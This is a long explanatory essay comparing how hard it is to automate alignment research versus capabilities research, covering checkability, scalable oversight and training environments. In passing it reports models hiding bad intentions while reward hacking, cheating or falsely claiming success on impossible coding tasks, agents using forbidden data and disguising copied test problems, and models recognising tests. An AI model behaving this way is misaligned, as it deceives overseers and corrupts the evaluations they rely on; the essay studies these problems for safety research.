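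The objection succeeds as far as ability goes. An AI that couldn't think conceptually would be a poor biologist and a poor alignment researcher, and probably a limited capabilities researcher. But some fields may need more of this ability than others. Capabilities researchers can often make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that lower a model's prediction error, even if nobody understands why they work. People working on the parts of alignment that resemble philosophy can't fall back on this kind of trial and error.

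### Two lopsided researchers

An AI that could improve any measure people gave it, but couldn't choose what to measure, would be very useful in capabilities research. People could ask it to reduce the computing power needed to reach a given prediction error, and they would only occasionally need to step in, when a benchmark became too easy or stopped reflecting anything useful. In alignment research, it could probably take a model that lies in half the cases on an honesty test and train it to lie in almost none. But it couldn't find out whether the model had become honest or had only learned to pass the test. It would therefore speed up both fields, but it wouldn't be an alignment MVP.

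This AI might also be a counterexample to Carlsmith's claim about loss of control. If somebody carelessly told it to maximise the number of computers it controlled, it could become very dangerous without ever being able to do expert alignment research.

It may be impossible to build an AI that is good at improving measures but hopeless at choosing them. To improve a difficult measure, a researcher usually has to choose other measures to track along the way. For example, an engineer whose large training run keeps failing has to work out which of its many internal quantities to watch. An AI that couldn't do this would do well on easy measures but get stuck on hard ones, including many in capabilities research. So an AI that can improve a wider range of measures is less likely to have this weakness.

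An AI that reasons superbly about philosophy but writes bad code would be little use in capabilities research, where it could suggest ideas but not test them. An alignment team could ask it what honesty means for a language model, or which unstated assumptions a safety plan depends on. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment mostly lacks ideas, this AI would be more valuable to the team than one with the opposite strengths. If the work is mostly engineering, it would help much less. For example, if engineering and experiments took 70% of the team's time and the AI did everything else instantly, the team would work only about 1.4 times faster.

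An AI that can only improve results on a given measure could not do all of alignment research, and neither could one that can only decide what to measure, but the two together might. The first could do most of capabilities research alone. If AI systems acquire these abilities at different times, alignment research can't be fully automated until they have both, whereas capabilities research could be mostly automated as soon as they are good at improving results on a given measure. AI systems seem to be developing in that direction so far, as they already write most of the code at Anthropic. Alignment research could still catch up quickly if the training that makes AI better at hard engineering problems also makes it better at deciding what to measure.

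## How well results can be checked in each field

People who expect AI to automate capabilities research before alignment research most often argue that capabilities results are easier to check. A lower prediction error is a clear result, but when a model scores better on an honesty test, researchers still have to judge what that shows about its behaviour outside the test.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why checking matters for automation. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for work that passes the check. Even if they don't, they can keep changing the model, its instructions and its tools until the work improves, as long as they can tell when it has. When the check is weak, the model may learn to appeal to the evaluators' biases, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also cheat outright, or the evaluators may not understand its work well enough to judge it.

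People can also judge work by how it was produced. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook might still trust it because professors wrote it and experts reviewed it. Researchers do this with each other. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, so they only have to look for honest mistakes. They may have less evidence of this kind about an AI, and Carlsmith infers that they would then have to examine the work itself more thoroughly.

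### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research into three classes according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise measure improved. His main example is a language model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. A lower loss means the model predicts text better, whatever anyone thinks of the method used to lower it. Alignment researchers also have numbers to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests.

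Carlsmith calls research "normal science" when people evaluate it as they do biology or physics, by asking whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are less precise, but scientists have a good record of answering them. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either tend to struggle. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run experiments, because they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

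People can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the far future, only by thought and argument. Carlsmith thinks they have a weak record of evaluating it, because their disagreements about it last so long.

| How people evaluate it | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| By a number | Lowering a model's error in predicting text | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests |
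| As normal science | Testing a hypothesis about why a change to training worked | Testing whether auditors can find an objective that researchers hid in a model |
| By argument | Drawing up an overall plan for building very capable AI | Defining what makes a system an agent, or working out how an AI might become dangerous |

Both fields include all three kinds of work, but in different proportions. Carlsmith doesn't list any conceptual capabilities research, and the closest thing he mentions is the plan in the table. Many of the founding works of alignment research are conceptual. He also classes much of the recent work in alignment as normal science, and thinks people should be about as optimistic about evaluating it as they are about evaluating biology.

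A study by Baker and colleagues suggests why alignment researchers can't rely on numbers alone. They trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it learned to hide those intentions while continuing to reward hack. Someone who looked only at how often the model expressed bad intentions would have called the training a success. The researchers found the problem because they also checked the model's behavior for reward hacking, which is visible on a test to anyone who looks for it. They might not have known where to look for a subtler fault.

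A project can also move from one class to another. When researchers first proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, models were too weak for a serious test, so people could only argue about the idea, but now they can run the experiment. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* builds on Carlsmith's classes to compare five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research. It also draws on the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who expects red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to be easier to automate than working out which threats to worry about.

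Some researchers think conceptual work is almost the only alignment research that matters, and others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence would require a lot of conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, just as they could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. People would still have to recognise when the MVP's conceptual research was as good as that of top experts.

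### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Most projects mix work that is easy to check with work that isn't, so it helps to look at individual tasks. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute use Leike's spectrum of research tasks, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. People can verify success on crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

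Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people are good at it, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another.

"Systematically" is the important word in this definition. Suppose nine reviewers judge a piece of research, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they share a misconception, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, however many reviewers there are. A model trained on their verdicts will also learn the misconception.

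Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can usually measure the thing they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once people rely on it, including in situations where it could do serious damage. They can't safely test this by putting the model in those situations, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results.

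It is hard to find out how good a proxy is. A hospital can learn how often a blood test misses a disease by following patients until the disease appears. Alignment researchers can do something similar by deliberately building dishonest models and counting how many their test catches. Suppose the test passes 95% of honest models but only 20% of these dishonest ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. But a dishonest model that arose by accident might be much better at recognising tests, and researchers could not detect this from their results on the models they built. If 90% of such accidental models pass, a pass multiplies the odds by less than 1.1, so it is very little evidence of honesty.

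Researchers in other sciences have also had flawed judgement and still made progress. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 with ending this belief. The mistake did little harm in the few decades it lasted, but wrongly believing that a dangerous AI is safe could be disastrous long before anyone corrects the error.

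### Outcomes that nobody can safely observe

Charlie Griffin, a colleague of theirs on the institute's alignment team, makes this his central point. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), he argues that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can observe safely. He says little in his note is new, but it sets out the problem unusually clearly.

Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to give it to a patient, who may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may not carry over to people.

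He then applies this to capabilities. Suppose a company wants an AI that is good at making money. It could train the AI to increase the value of a simulated trading account, which is safe but not very realistic. It could use a real account, or even tell the AI to raise the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each option gives more direct feedback than the last and carries more financial and legal risk. But the risk increases gradually, and a reckless company could survive several failures and learn from them.

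Even a fuzzy task can get feedback from its later effects. A document about a company's culture is hard to score, but its effects may show up in profits. A capabilities research idea is also hard to judge in isolation, but good ideas eventually improve benchmark scores. This feedback may be rare, which makes training harder, but Griffin thinks the shortage affects alignment and capabilities research more equally than the danger does.

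The direct experiment in alignment would be to release a superintelligence, watch for a catastrophe and then correct the AI's weights, but nobody can run it. The safest alternative is to reward an AI for research that looks good to human evaluators, which may only teach it to produce research that looks good. Griffin doubts that alignment has an option in between that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. He argues that people doing automated capabilities research can collect their feedback without much danger, even though the research could produce a dangerous AI.

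Griffin says the argument depends on how much we can learn from today's experiments about AI that is more capable than people, and on whether AI will improve gradually or in sudden jumps. A commenter replied that progress so far has been rapid but very continuous, and that developers now release models more often, so each model differs less from the last.

Gradual progress helps because when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can test their methods on a model too weak to do lasting harm, and the next one probably won't be very different. But at some point a model will be able to do lasting harm for the first time, and researchers won't have been able to test what a model does when it has that option. Small steps also help only if people have time to study each one. If automated capabilities research produces a new model every week, progress could be smooth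 and still too fast for anyone to learn from.

The same commenter pointed out that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. To match human experts, an automated researcher doesn't need better feedback than they have, but its developers would have trouble telling when it had succeeded.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued more broadly that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, but must rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. He concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove the difference. Carlsmith replied that he thought this was very possible.

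Revenue is a crude measure, though. A company may not know for years whether a research programme increased revenue, and it has too few such results to train a model on. Some kinds of misalignment do reduce revenue, because customers will stop paying for a coding assistant that fakes its test results. But revenue wouldn't reveal a model that serves customers well only until it has a chance to do something else.

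### Capabilities research is hard to check too

Even when a task is clearly defined, its results are only as reliable as the scoring. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from April 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models probably cheat less on ordinary tasks, where they can succeed honestly. But researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution, so impossible tasks may be representative of some research.

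Cheating therefore slows down the automation of capabilities research as well. Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies have their own reasons to solve such problems. If they learn to check AI's work in biology, for example, the same methods might work for alignment experiments, which are probably about as hard to judge.

He finds this only partly reassuring. Once AI is good at capabilities research, a company might focus almost entirely on that and leave biology for later. By the time it solved the general problem of checking results, much of the time for alignment research would be gone, and its AI systems might be powerful enough to scheme. Companies can also tolerate more errors in most of their work than in alignment research. A method that catches nine out of ten serious problems could be worth a fortune for judging business plans but might not be good enough for alignment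 plans, where a missed flaw could be fatal.

### Using experiments and proofs to check arguments

If AI could do experimental alignment research as well as top experts, people could use it to get better at judging conceptual research. Carlsmith suggests several experiments. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people spot them. Or they could train a model only on text from before a certain date and check its forecasts of later events.

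In each of these experiments, somebody already knows the answer. Researchers would have to assume that a method that works there also works when nobody knows the answer. This is a weaker assumption than trusting the AI outright, and they could test it in many subjects. But alignment's hardest questions may be unlike those in any subject they test. For example, a philosopher has to understand a mistake to plant it in an argument, so an experiment with planted mistakes can't measure how well people detect mistakes that no philosopher has thought of.

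Mathematical proof offers a stricter check. An AI could write a theorem about alignment along with its proof, and a computer program could verify every step. People wouldn't have to trust the AI or follow the proof, but they would have to decide whether the theorem was about the right thing. A proof that a system never deceives anyone is only as good as its definition of deception, and no program can verify that the definition matches what people mean. Proof is therefore most useful where people already know exactly what they want. Carlsmith thinks that much of the value of formal alignment research so far has come from finding good definitions, so he counts that part as conceptual.

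### AI help for human judges

Scalable oversight is meant to help with the remaining judgements. Its methods include training a model to find flaws, breaking a question into smaller ones, and having AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an early experiment from his time at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and recorded what they had done. OpenAI used this data to train a critic model, which became much better at finding such bugs. Leike estimated that achieving the same improvement through pre-training would take about 30 times more computing power.

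The critic was meant to make people better judges, so the team asked people to decide, without running the code, whether programs written by a model were correct. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier finding that critiques helped people spot more flaws in summaries, because someone who spots more flaws may still be no better at deciding whether the work as a whole is correct.

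Another of the team's experiments produced a clearer improvement. The team trained one model to solve primary-school mathematics problems correctly, a second to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a third, smaller model to tell the two apart. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became more accurate and took less time. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people found its solutions harder to check. But the model that wrote clear solutions solved fewer problems than it could have. The problems also had known answers, so the experiment shows that training can make solutions easier to follow, but not that people can judge work without clear right answers this way.

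Carlsmith illustrates the limits of human evaluation with a team of crowdworkers, who probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory even if someone divided it into many small questions and AIs debated each one for them. Expert alignment researchers would be in a much better position to evaluate an alignment MVP, because it only needs to be as good at alignment research as they are.

More specifically, Bowkis and colleagues object that if people break a fuzzy question into parts, some of the parts will be fuzzy too. For instance, someone deciding whether a new AI is scheming may have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Dividing the question helps if this judgment is easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often that will be true in alignment. People also have to put the answers back together, which is difficult when several of them could rest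 on the same mistaken assumption. A commenter on Griffin's note imagined giving each part to a different genius, with a great mathematician approving the mathematics and engineers approving the design, but said he wouldn't bet the world on it.

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike now thinks that alignment research could be largely automated even without a general solution to fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to make scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that more reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers, so methods that encourage better reasoning had nothing to improve.

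Leike's optimism comes from areas where researchers have found something to measure. One is the alignment of released models. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an AI that will be shut down unless it harms people, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A separate model scores the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025, and simple additions to their training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

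Leike considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise the test. For one model, the team found and removed training data that made it more likely to recognise tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and behaved better. Leike concluded that test awareness has some effect but accounts for little of the improvement. He also acknowledged that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

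Leike's other measurable areas include weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers and calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

(strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after learning from the supervisor, and the best score is 80%, then the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor's score and the best score, a fraction of 0.75. An AI can try to raise this fraction without a person judging its ideas.

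One reader objected that although researchers can calculate this number, it doesn't reflect the hard problem they want to study. The weak model stands in for a human supervising a superhuman AI, and Leike himself had warned in 2024 that people differ from small models. In the results he presented then, strong models often did much better than their supervisors on standard language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which answers people would prefer, the task he cared about. So an AI could improve the number quickly, and people would still have to judge how much of the improvement applied to human supervisors.

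Leike accepts that research taste may be hard to automate. He suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas, including dull ones, and keeping the best findings. The models could then repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This would catch results that were due to chance, but not an experiment that measures the wrong thing, since it would give the same misleading result every time. Somebody also has to decide which findings are interesting, though this is probably easier than knowing in advance which ideas will lead to them.

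He adds that decisions about taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would let it do far more. If these decisions took 5% of the time and AI did everything else instantly, the team could work up to 20 times faster, even without an alignment MVP. The actual gain in late 2025 was much smaller. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were right about the tools' value, each person was doing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much work with them.

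A commenter questioned whether anyone could separate judgement from engineering. A model that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and it makes too many of these decisions throughout the work for people to check. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much, and that people would keep reviewing the important results for some time. He agreed that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

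He is probably right about most of these decisions, but it can be hard to know which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can read the filename, it can identify what is being tested, so its good behaviour is very weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. The code could still run perfectly and the results look excellent. A capabilities researcher's AI could make an equally small mistake that makes a training method look better than it is, but she would probably find out when she used the method on a larger model and got a higher prediction error than expected.

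## Training data and practice environments for AI researchers

Even if people could check alignment research perfectly, an AI researcher in training would still need examples of good research to learn from and research tasks to attempt. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, because training can't reinforce successes that never occur. A shortage of examples or tasks could therefore delay automation even in a field whose results are easy to check.

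### What a model learns research from

Models first learn about research in pre-training, from papers, textbooks, code and online discussions, and they seem to learn the most common methods best. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that can use tools and run code by themselves) a base model and let them train it however they liked. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Only agents built on Anthropic's Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and they used it as a second step after fine-tuning, as a well-known project had done before. Rank and colleagues think agents find supervised fine-tuning easy because the internet has so many examples of it.

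Most published papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out the earlier attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. A model trained only on papers may learn what a finished result looks like but not what to do when an experiment fails. AI companies' internal code, chat logs and experiment trackers are a better record of how researchers respond to failed experiments.

Experts can also teach a model directly by choosing the better of two research proposals or marking the mistakes in a report. Experts can reward qualities that no automatic scorer detects, but their time is expensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, while an AI researcher cost roughly $4 an hour to run.

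Finally, a model can practise in a reinforcement learning environment, which gives it a task and some tools, then automatically scores its work and uses the score as the reward. Once somebody has built the environment, the model can practise in it thousands of times without further help from an expert.

### How much of it each field has

Capabilities research has plenty of training data and practice environments. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) set out to compare AI agents with human engineers at six stages of AI development, from pre-training to running models on a computer cluster. They found a mature human-built system to use as the standard at each stage, and for most stages the software or the recipe was public. They also list twelve earlier benchmarks that cover parts of the same work. One of their tasks comes with 655 ready-made practice problems, each with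 its own automatic verifier.

Some alignment problems already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues studied ten well-known alignment failures, including deception and flattery, and had three to five benchmarks to practise on for each, plus another held back for testing. But they chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as scalable oversight, where nobody has an equally good measure of success.

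The number of papers in alignment and in capabilities is a poor guide to which field has the better training data, mainly because a developer needs examples that are reliably good. If two groups of alignment researchers each consider the other's work worthless, a model trained on everything they have written will learn to imitate both. The totals would also depend on where we counted the large literature on human feedback, which belongs to both fields.

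The shortage of alignment experts matters much more for judging long research projects than for judging small pieces of work. To make SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems, or about 5,100 reviews in total. Suppose an alignment dataset needed the same number of reviews, and only 200 people in the world could judge alignment research well enough to do them. Each person would have about 25 reviews. At half an hour per review, that would take less than two working days. If each item were a whole research project that took two days to assess, it would take about 50 working days, and the reviewers might still disagree.

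The programming problems were still unreliable after thousands of reviews. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. About 59% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, even though experts mostly agree on what counts as a correct answer in programming.

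AI researchers will produce some of the missing records themselves. Chen and colleagues built AI researchers that posted every result, including those from methods that failed, to a shared forum with a copy of the code. A few weeks of this can produce more documented failures than a small field has published in years. But these records exist only for work that already has a scorer, so alignment's shortage of data could shrink quickly for measurable problems and hardly at all for the rest.

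Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that some researchers should now write up well-defined projects instead of carrying them out, so that AI systems can start on them as soon as they are capable enough. He also wants safety teams to have procedures that they can plug each new model into on the day it is ready. He guesses that most developers already have such procedures for capabilities work, for instance to turn each new large model into a smaller one that is nearly as good.

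### The parts of an environment

The middle column of the table describes PostTrainBench, an environment for capabilities research. The right-hand column describes a similar environment that a developer could build for alignment research.

| | Improving a small model | Finding a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A base model and a target benchmark, with no training data or starter code | A model that may have a hidden objective, and a description of how it is supposed to behave |
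| Tools | A terminal, the web and one H100, a chip for training AI | A terminal, the model's weights and software for inspecting its internals |
| Limit | Ten hours | Ten hours and a fixed number of conversations with the model |
| Scorer | The trained model's score on the benchmark's test questions | Whether the agent identifies the hidden objective, with a deduction for false alarms |
| Defences against cheating | A second model looks for forbidden data and swapped models, and a cheat gets only the base model's score | Some of the models have no flaw, and the agent can't reach the records of how the developer planted the others |

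Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure agents. A developer could also train agents on it by using the score as the reward, but this would be slow. Each run takes up to 10 hours of chip time and costs up to about $30, so 10,000 runs would take up to 100,000 hours and cost up to about $300,000. By comparison, a model can attempt a mathematics problem in minutes. Alignment and capabilities research both face this difficulty, because any environment in which agents do realistic research has to give them time to run experiments.

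Defences against cheating matter even more in training than in testing, because cheating on a test gives researchers a misleading score, whereas undetected cheating in training is reinforced by the algorithm. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases in which agents had used forbidden data or models, even though the agents generally knew the rules. The best-performing agent, Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. It once copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's models, but did so several hours later, after its other attempts had failed. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

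Good defences against cheating require someone to anticipate the cheat. In one *Singularity-Bench* task, an agent trains a language model from scratch, and the scorer measures how well the model predicts each next word in private documents. A badly built model could get an excellent score by looking ahead at the word it is meant to predict. Zhou and colleagues therefore also make the model write the last words of 500 passages, with no text ahead to look at. If the model gets none of them right, the agent fails. An alignment environment needs similar checks, but to design them the developer has to imagine how a model could look aligned without being aligned, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

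### What the capabilities scores measure

Earlier benchmarks tested narrower skills. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and by 2025 agents could score well enough for a medal in up to 47% of them. RE-Bench sets open-ended research engineering tasks and compares agents with human experts on the same tasks. It gives agents more freedom than most benchmarks do, but Zhou and colleagues judge that it covers only part of AI development and is only partly realistic.

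PostTrainBench combines four base models with seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and health advice. The overall score is a weighted average in which each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the developer's own post-trained release of the same base model. The formula gives more weight to benchmarks on which developers gained less. A point on health advice, where developers gained 34 points, counts about two and a half times as much as a point on using software tools, where they gained 84.

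In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official models. Much of the agent's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the base models reached 18.1% without further training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. The base models often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30% mostly by fixing this, but would need more sophisticated methods to go much further.

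Newer agents have gone further. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, in tests on one of the four base models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official model and 4.5% for the base model, closing about four-fifths of the gap. But success can vary greatly between attempts. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes six preliminary runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its best attempt to improve a small model's coding produced a score of 54.3%, well above the 32.0% that Opus 4.6 had achieved. In another run, on competition mathematics, it spent 72% of its time working out why training was slow, which left 83 minutes for training and evaluation, and made no reliable gain.

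These scores don't reflect the breadth of real post-training. One agent trained a model to score 89% on the benchmark for using software tools, while Google's official version of the same model scored 67%. But the agent only had to improve that one skill, whereas Google also wanted a model that could hold a conversation, write code and behave safely.

Singularity-Bench comes closer to testing the whole job. Agents build the main systems, mostly on powerful hardware and with up to twelve hours for each task, and Zhou and colleagues run human-built systems on the same machines for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, with an overall index of 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Zhou and colleagues cut off internet access so that the agents couldn't look up existing solutions, but a model may still remember public code from pre-training.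 The result is therefore better evidence that AI can rebuild good systems than that it can invent better ones. Rebuilding them well in half a day would still be useful practice for an automated capabilities researcher, and the developer could score every attempt automatically.

### Practice for alignment researchers

A developer can turn PostTrainBench into an alignment environment by replacing its benchmarks with tests of honesty or flattery, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did. They found that their AI researchers had to practise on several benchmarks for each failure, because methods developed on only one did not improve the model's behaviour more generally. An environment like this leaves out failures that nobody can measure yet, so developers would need other kinds of task to teach an AI to find them.

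One possible practice task is finding a flaw that the developer has planted in a model. For example, the developer could secretly train a model to favour a particular company, then ask the agent to discover what is wrong with it. Scoring is easy because the developer knows the answer, and the same program can plant thousands of different flaws to create more tasks.

The scorer has to limit the number of guesses or deduct points for wrong ones, because otherwise the agent could get credit by listing every flaw it can think of. The agent could also learn to detect signs that a flaw was planted instead of finding the flaw itself. Training a model on a small, unusual dataset may leave recognisable traces in its weights, and an agent that learned to look for them would score well in the environment but miss a flaw that arose in ordinary training. The developer can vary the method of planting,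 but can't be sure that any of the methods resembles the way a dangerous flaw would arise. The agent also gets no practice at deciding whether a strange behaviour is a flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team asks an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. This is closer to reviewing automated research, where the danger is a convincing mistake. However, the reviewing agent would mostly see errors that another AI could introduce deliberately, and these may look quite different from an honest researcher's mistakes.

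An agent could also practise predicting the results of experiments. It might receive the full plan of an unpublished experiment and estimate the probability that a certain kind of training will halve the rate at which a model lies. A suitable measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the agent's probability and o is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that considers the result 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it has no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

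This environment would be easy to expand, since developers could run many small experiments just to produce questions. It might also teach some research taste, because a person who can predict which experiments will work doesn't waste time on the others. But the agent never has to choose a question or design an experiment, and the score doesn't depend on whether the experiment was worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues make the more serious objection that an agent might learn to predict the results of honesty tests without learning much about honesty, if the tests don't measure it reliably.

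The most realistic practice would be to continue a real project. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the code, meeting notes and draft documents from a project that people have since completed, then comparing the agent's next steps with what human researchers do. The agent would have to interpret messy results and decide what to try next, which the other environments mostly leave out.

Such projects are scarce. The agent must not have seen the outcome, so the project must have finished after the agent's training data was collected. Each time a developer trains a model on more recent data, some projects become unusable. The researchers must also have kept good notes and be willing to share them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker models with older training data would have more projects to work on. This helps researchers study how well this kind of training works, but it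 doesn't help them train the newest model.

Scoring a project is difficult too. If the scorer compares the agent's conclusion with the published one, it will penalise an agent that takes a better route and discovers something else, and reward one that repeats the original team's mistake. Experts could judge the agent's work on its merits, but that would again take two days per project, and the experts would again disagree. The environment that leaves out the least therefore also has the fewest tasks and the least reliable scorer.

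Other safety work may be easier to practise. Hobbhahn thinks the main obstacle to building good monitors, which watch another AI for harmful behaviour, is the lack of a large and varied set of realistic environments. Ideally, each environment would involve a complicated task but make bad behaviour easy to confirm afterwards, for instance by checking whether a file contains a particular piece of text. He also thinks specialised AI systems might be able to build and maintain millions of high-quality safety tests at least one generation before AI can automate AI research in general. If so, much of the practice material for alignment research could be available before capabilities research is fully automated, although people would still have to decide which threats the tests should cover.

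### Whether practice carries over

Alignment research may not need environments for its fuzziest work if models can learn the skills from other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this suggestion to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. As developers widen the range of tasks in reinforcement learning, most of them checkable, the model could also become good at tasks that nobody can check. People learn partly in this way, as when a good education in physics helps someone think clearly about questions that no experiment can settle.

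Models already write well, which is some evidence that practice on mathematics and code also helps with fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human judgements of it or on the models' criticism of their own work. They think this training explains the models' skill better. They consider training on human feedback unlikely to work for tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, so it would not explain skill at those tasks.

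The best guess of Leike's team at Anthropic is that more reasoning doesn't help on fuzzy tasks. This also counts somewhat against Amodei's suggestion, because if practice on checkable tasks mainly teaches a model to reason for longer, it may not help much with fuzzy tasks either. But the guess is based on experiments in 2025, and models trained on a wider range of tasks might do better.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that even if skills do carry over, that would be hard to confirm. Someone has to judge a model's work on a fuzzy task to measure how much it has improved. If human judgement is systematically flawed, a model that has only become more persuasive may score as well as one that has improved. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this, though neither is ready. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict the result without measuring it, or find better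 ways to judge the fuzzy task, perhaps with scalable oversight.

One partial test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and then give it fuzzy ones that specialists can judge well but most people can't, such as spotting a badly designed experiment in an unfamiliar branch of biology. Another would be to try several kinds of practice on older models and see which most improves their work on research projects completed since those models were trained. If practice on predicting experiments helped in nine out of ten scientific fields, and practice on mathematics helped in two, a developer would have good reason to prefer the first for alignment, but would still be guessing that alignment resembled the nine fields and not the tenth.

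The objection is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on automated alignment research than to doubt that it will arrive soon. If Amodei is right, AI may become expert at alignment research at nearly the same time as capabilities research, even if no one has built environments for the hardest parts. But people would find out much sooner that AI had become expert at capabilities research, because they could see the results in better models.

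### Environments that train both kinds of researcher

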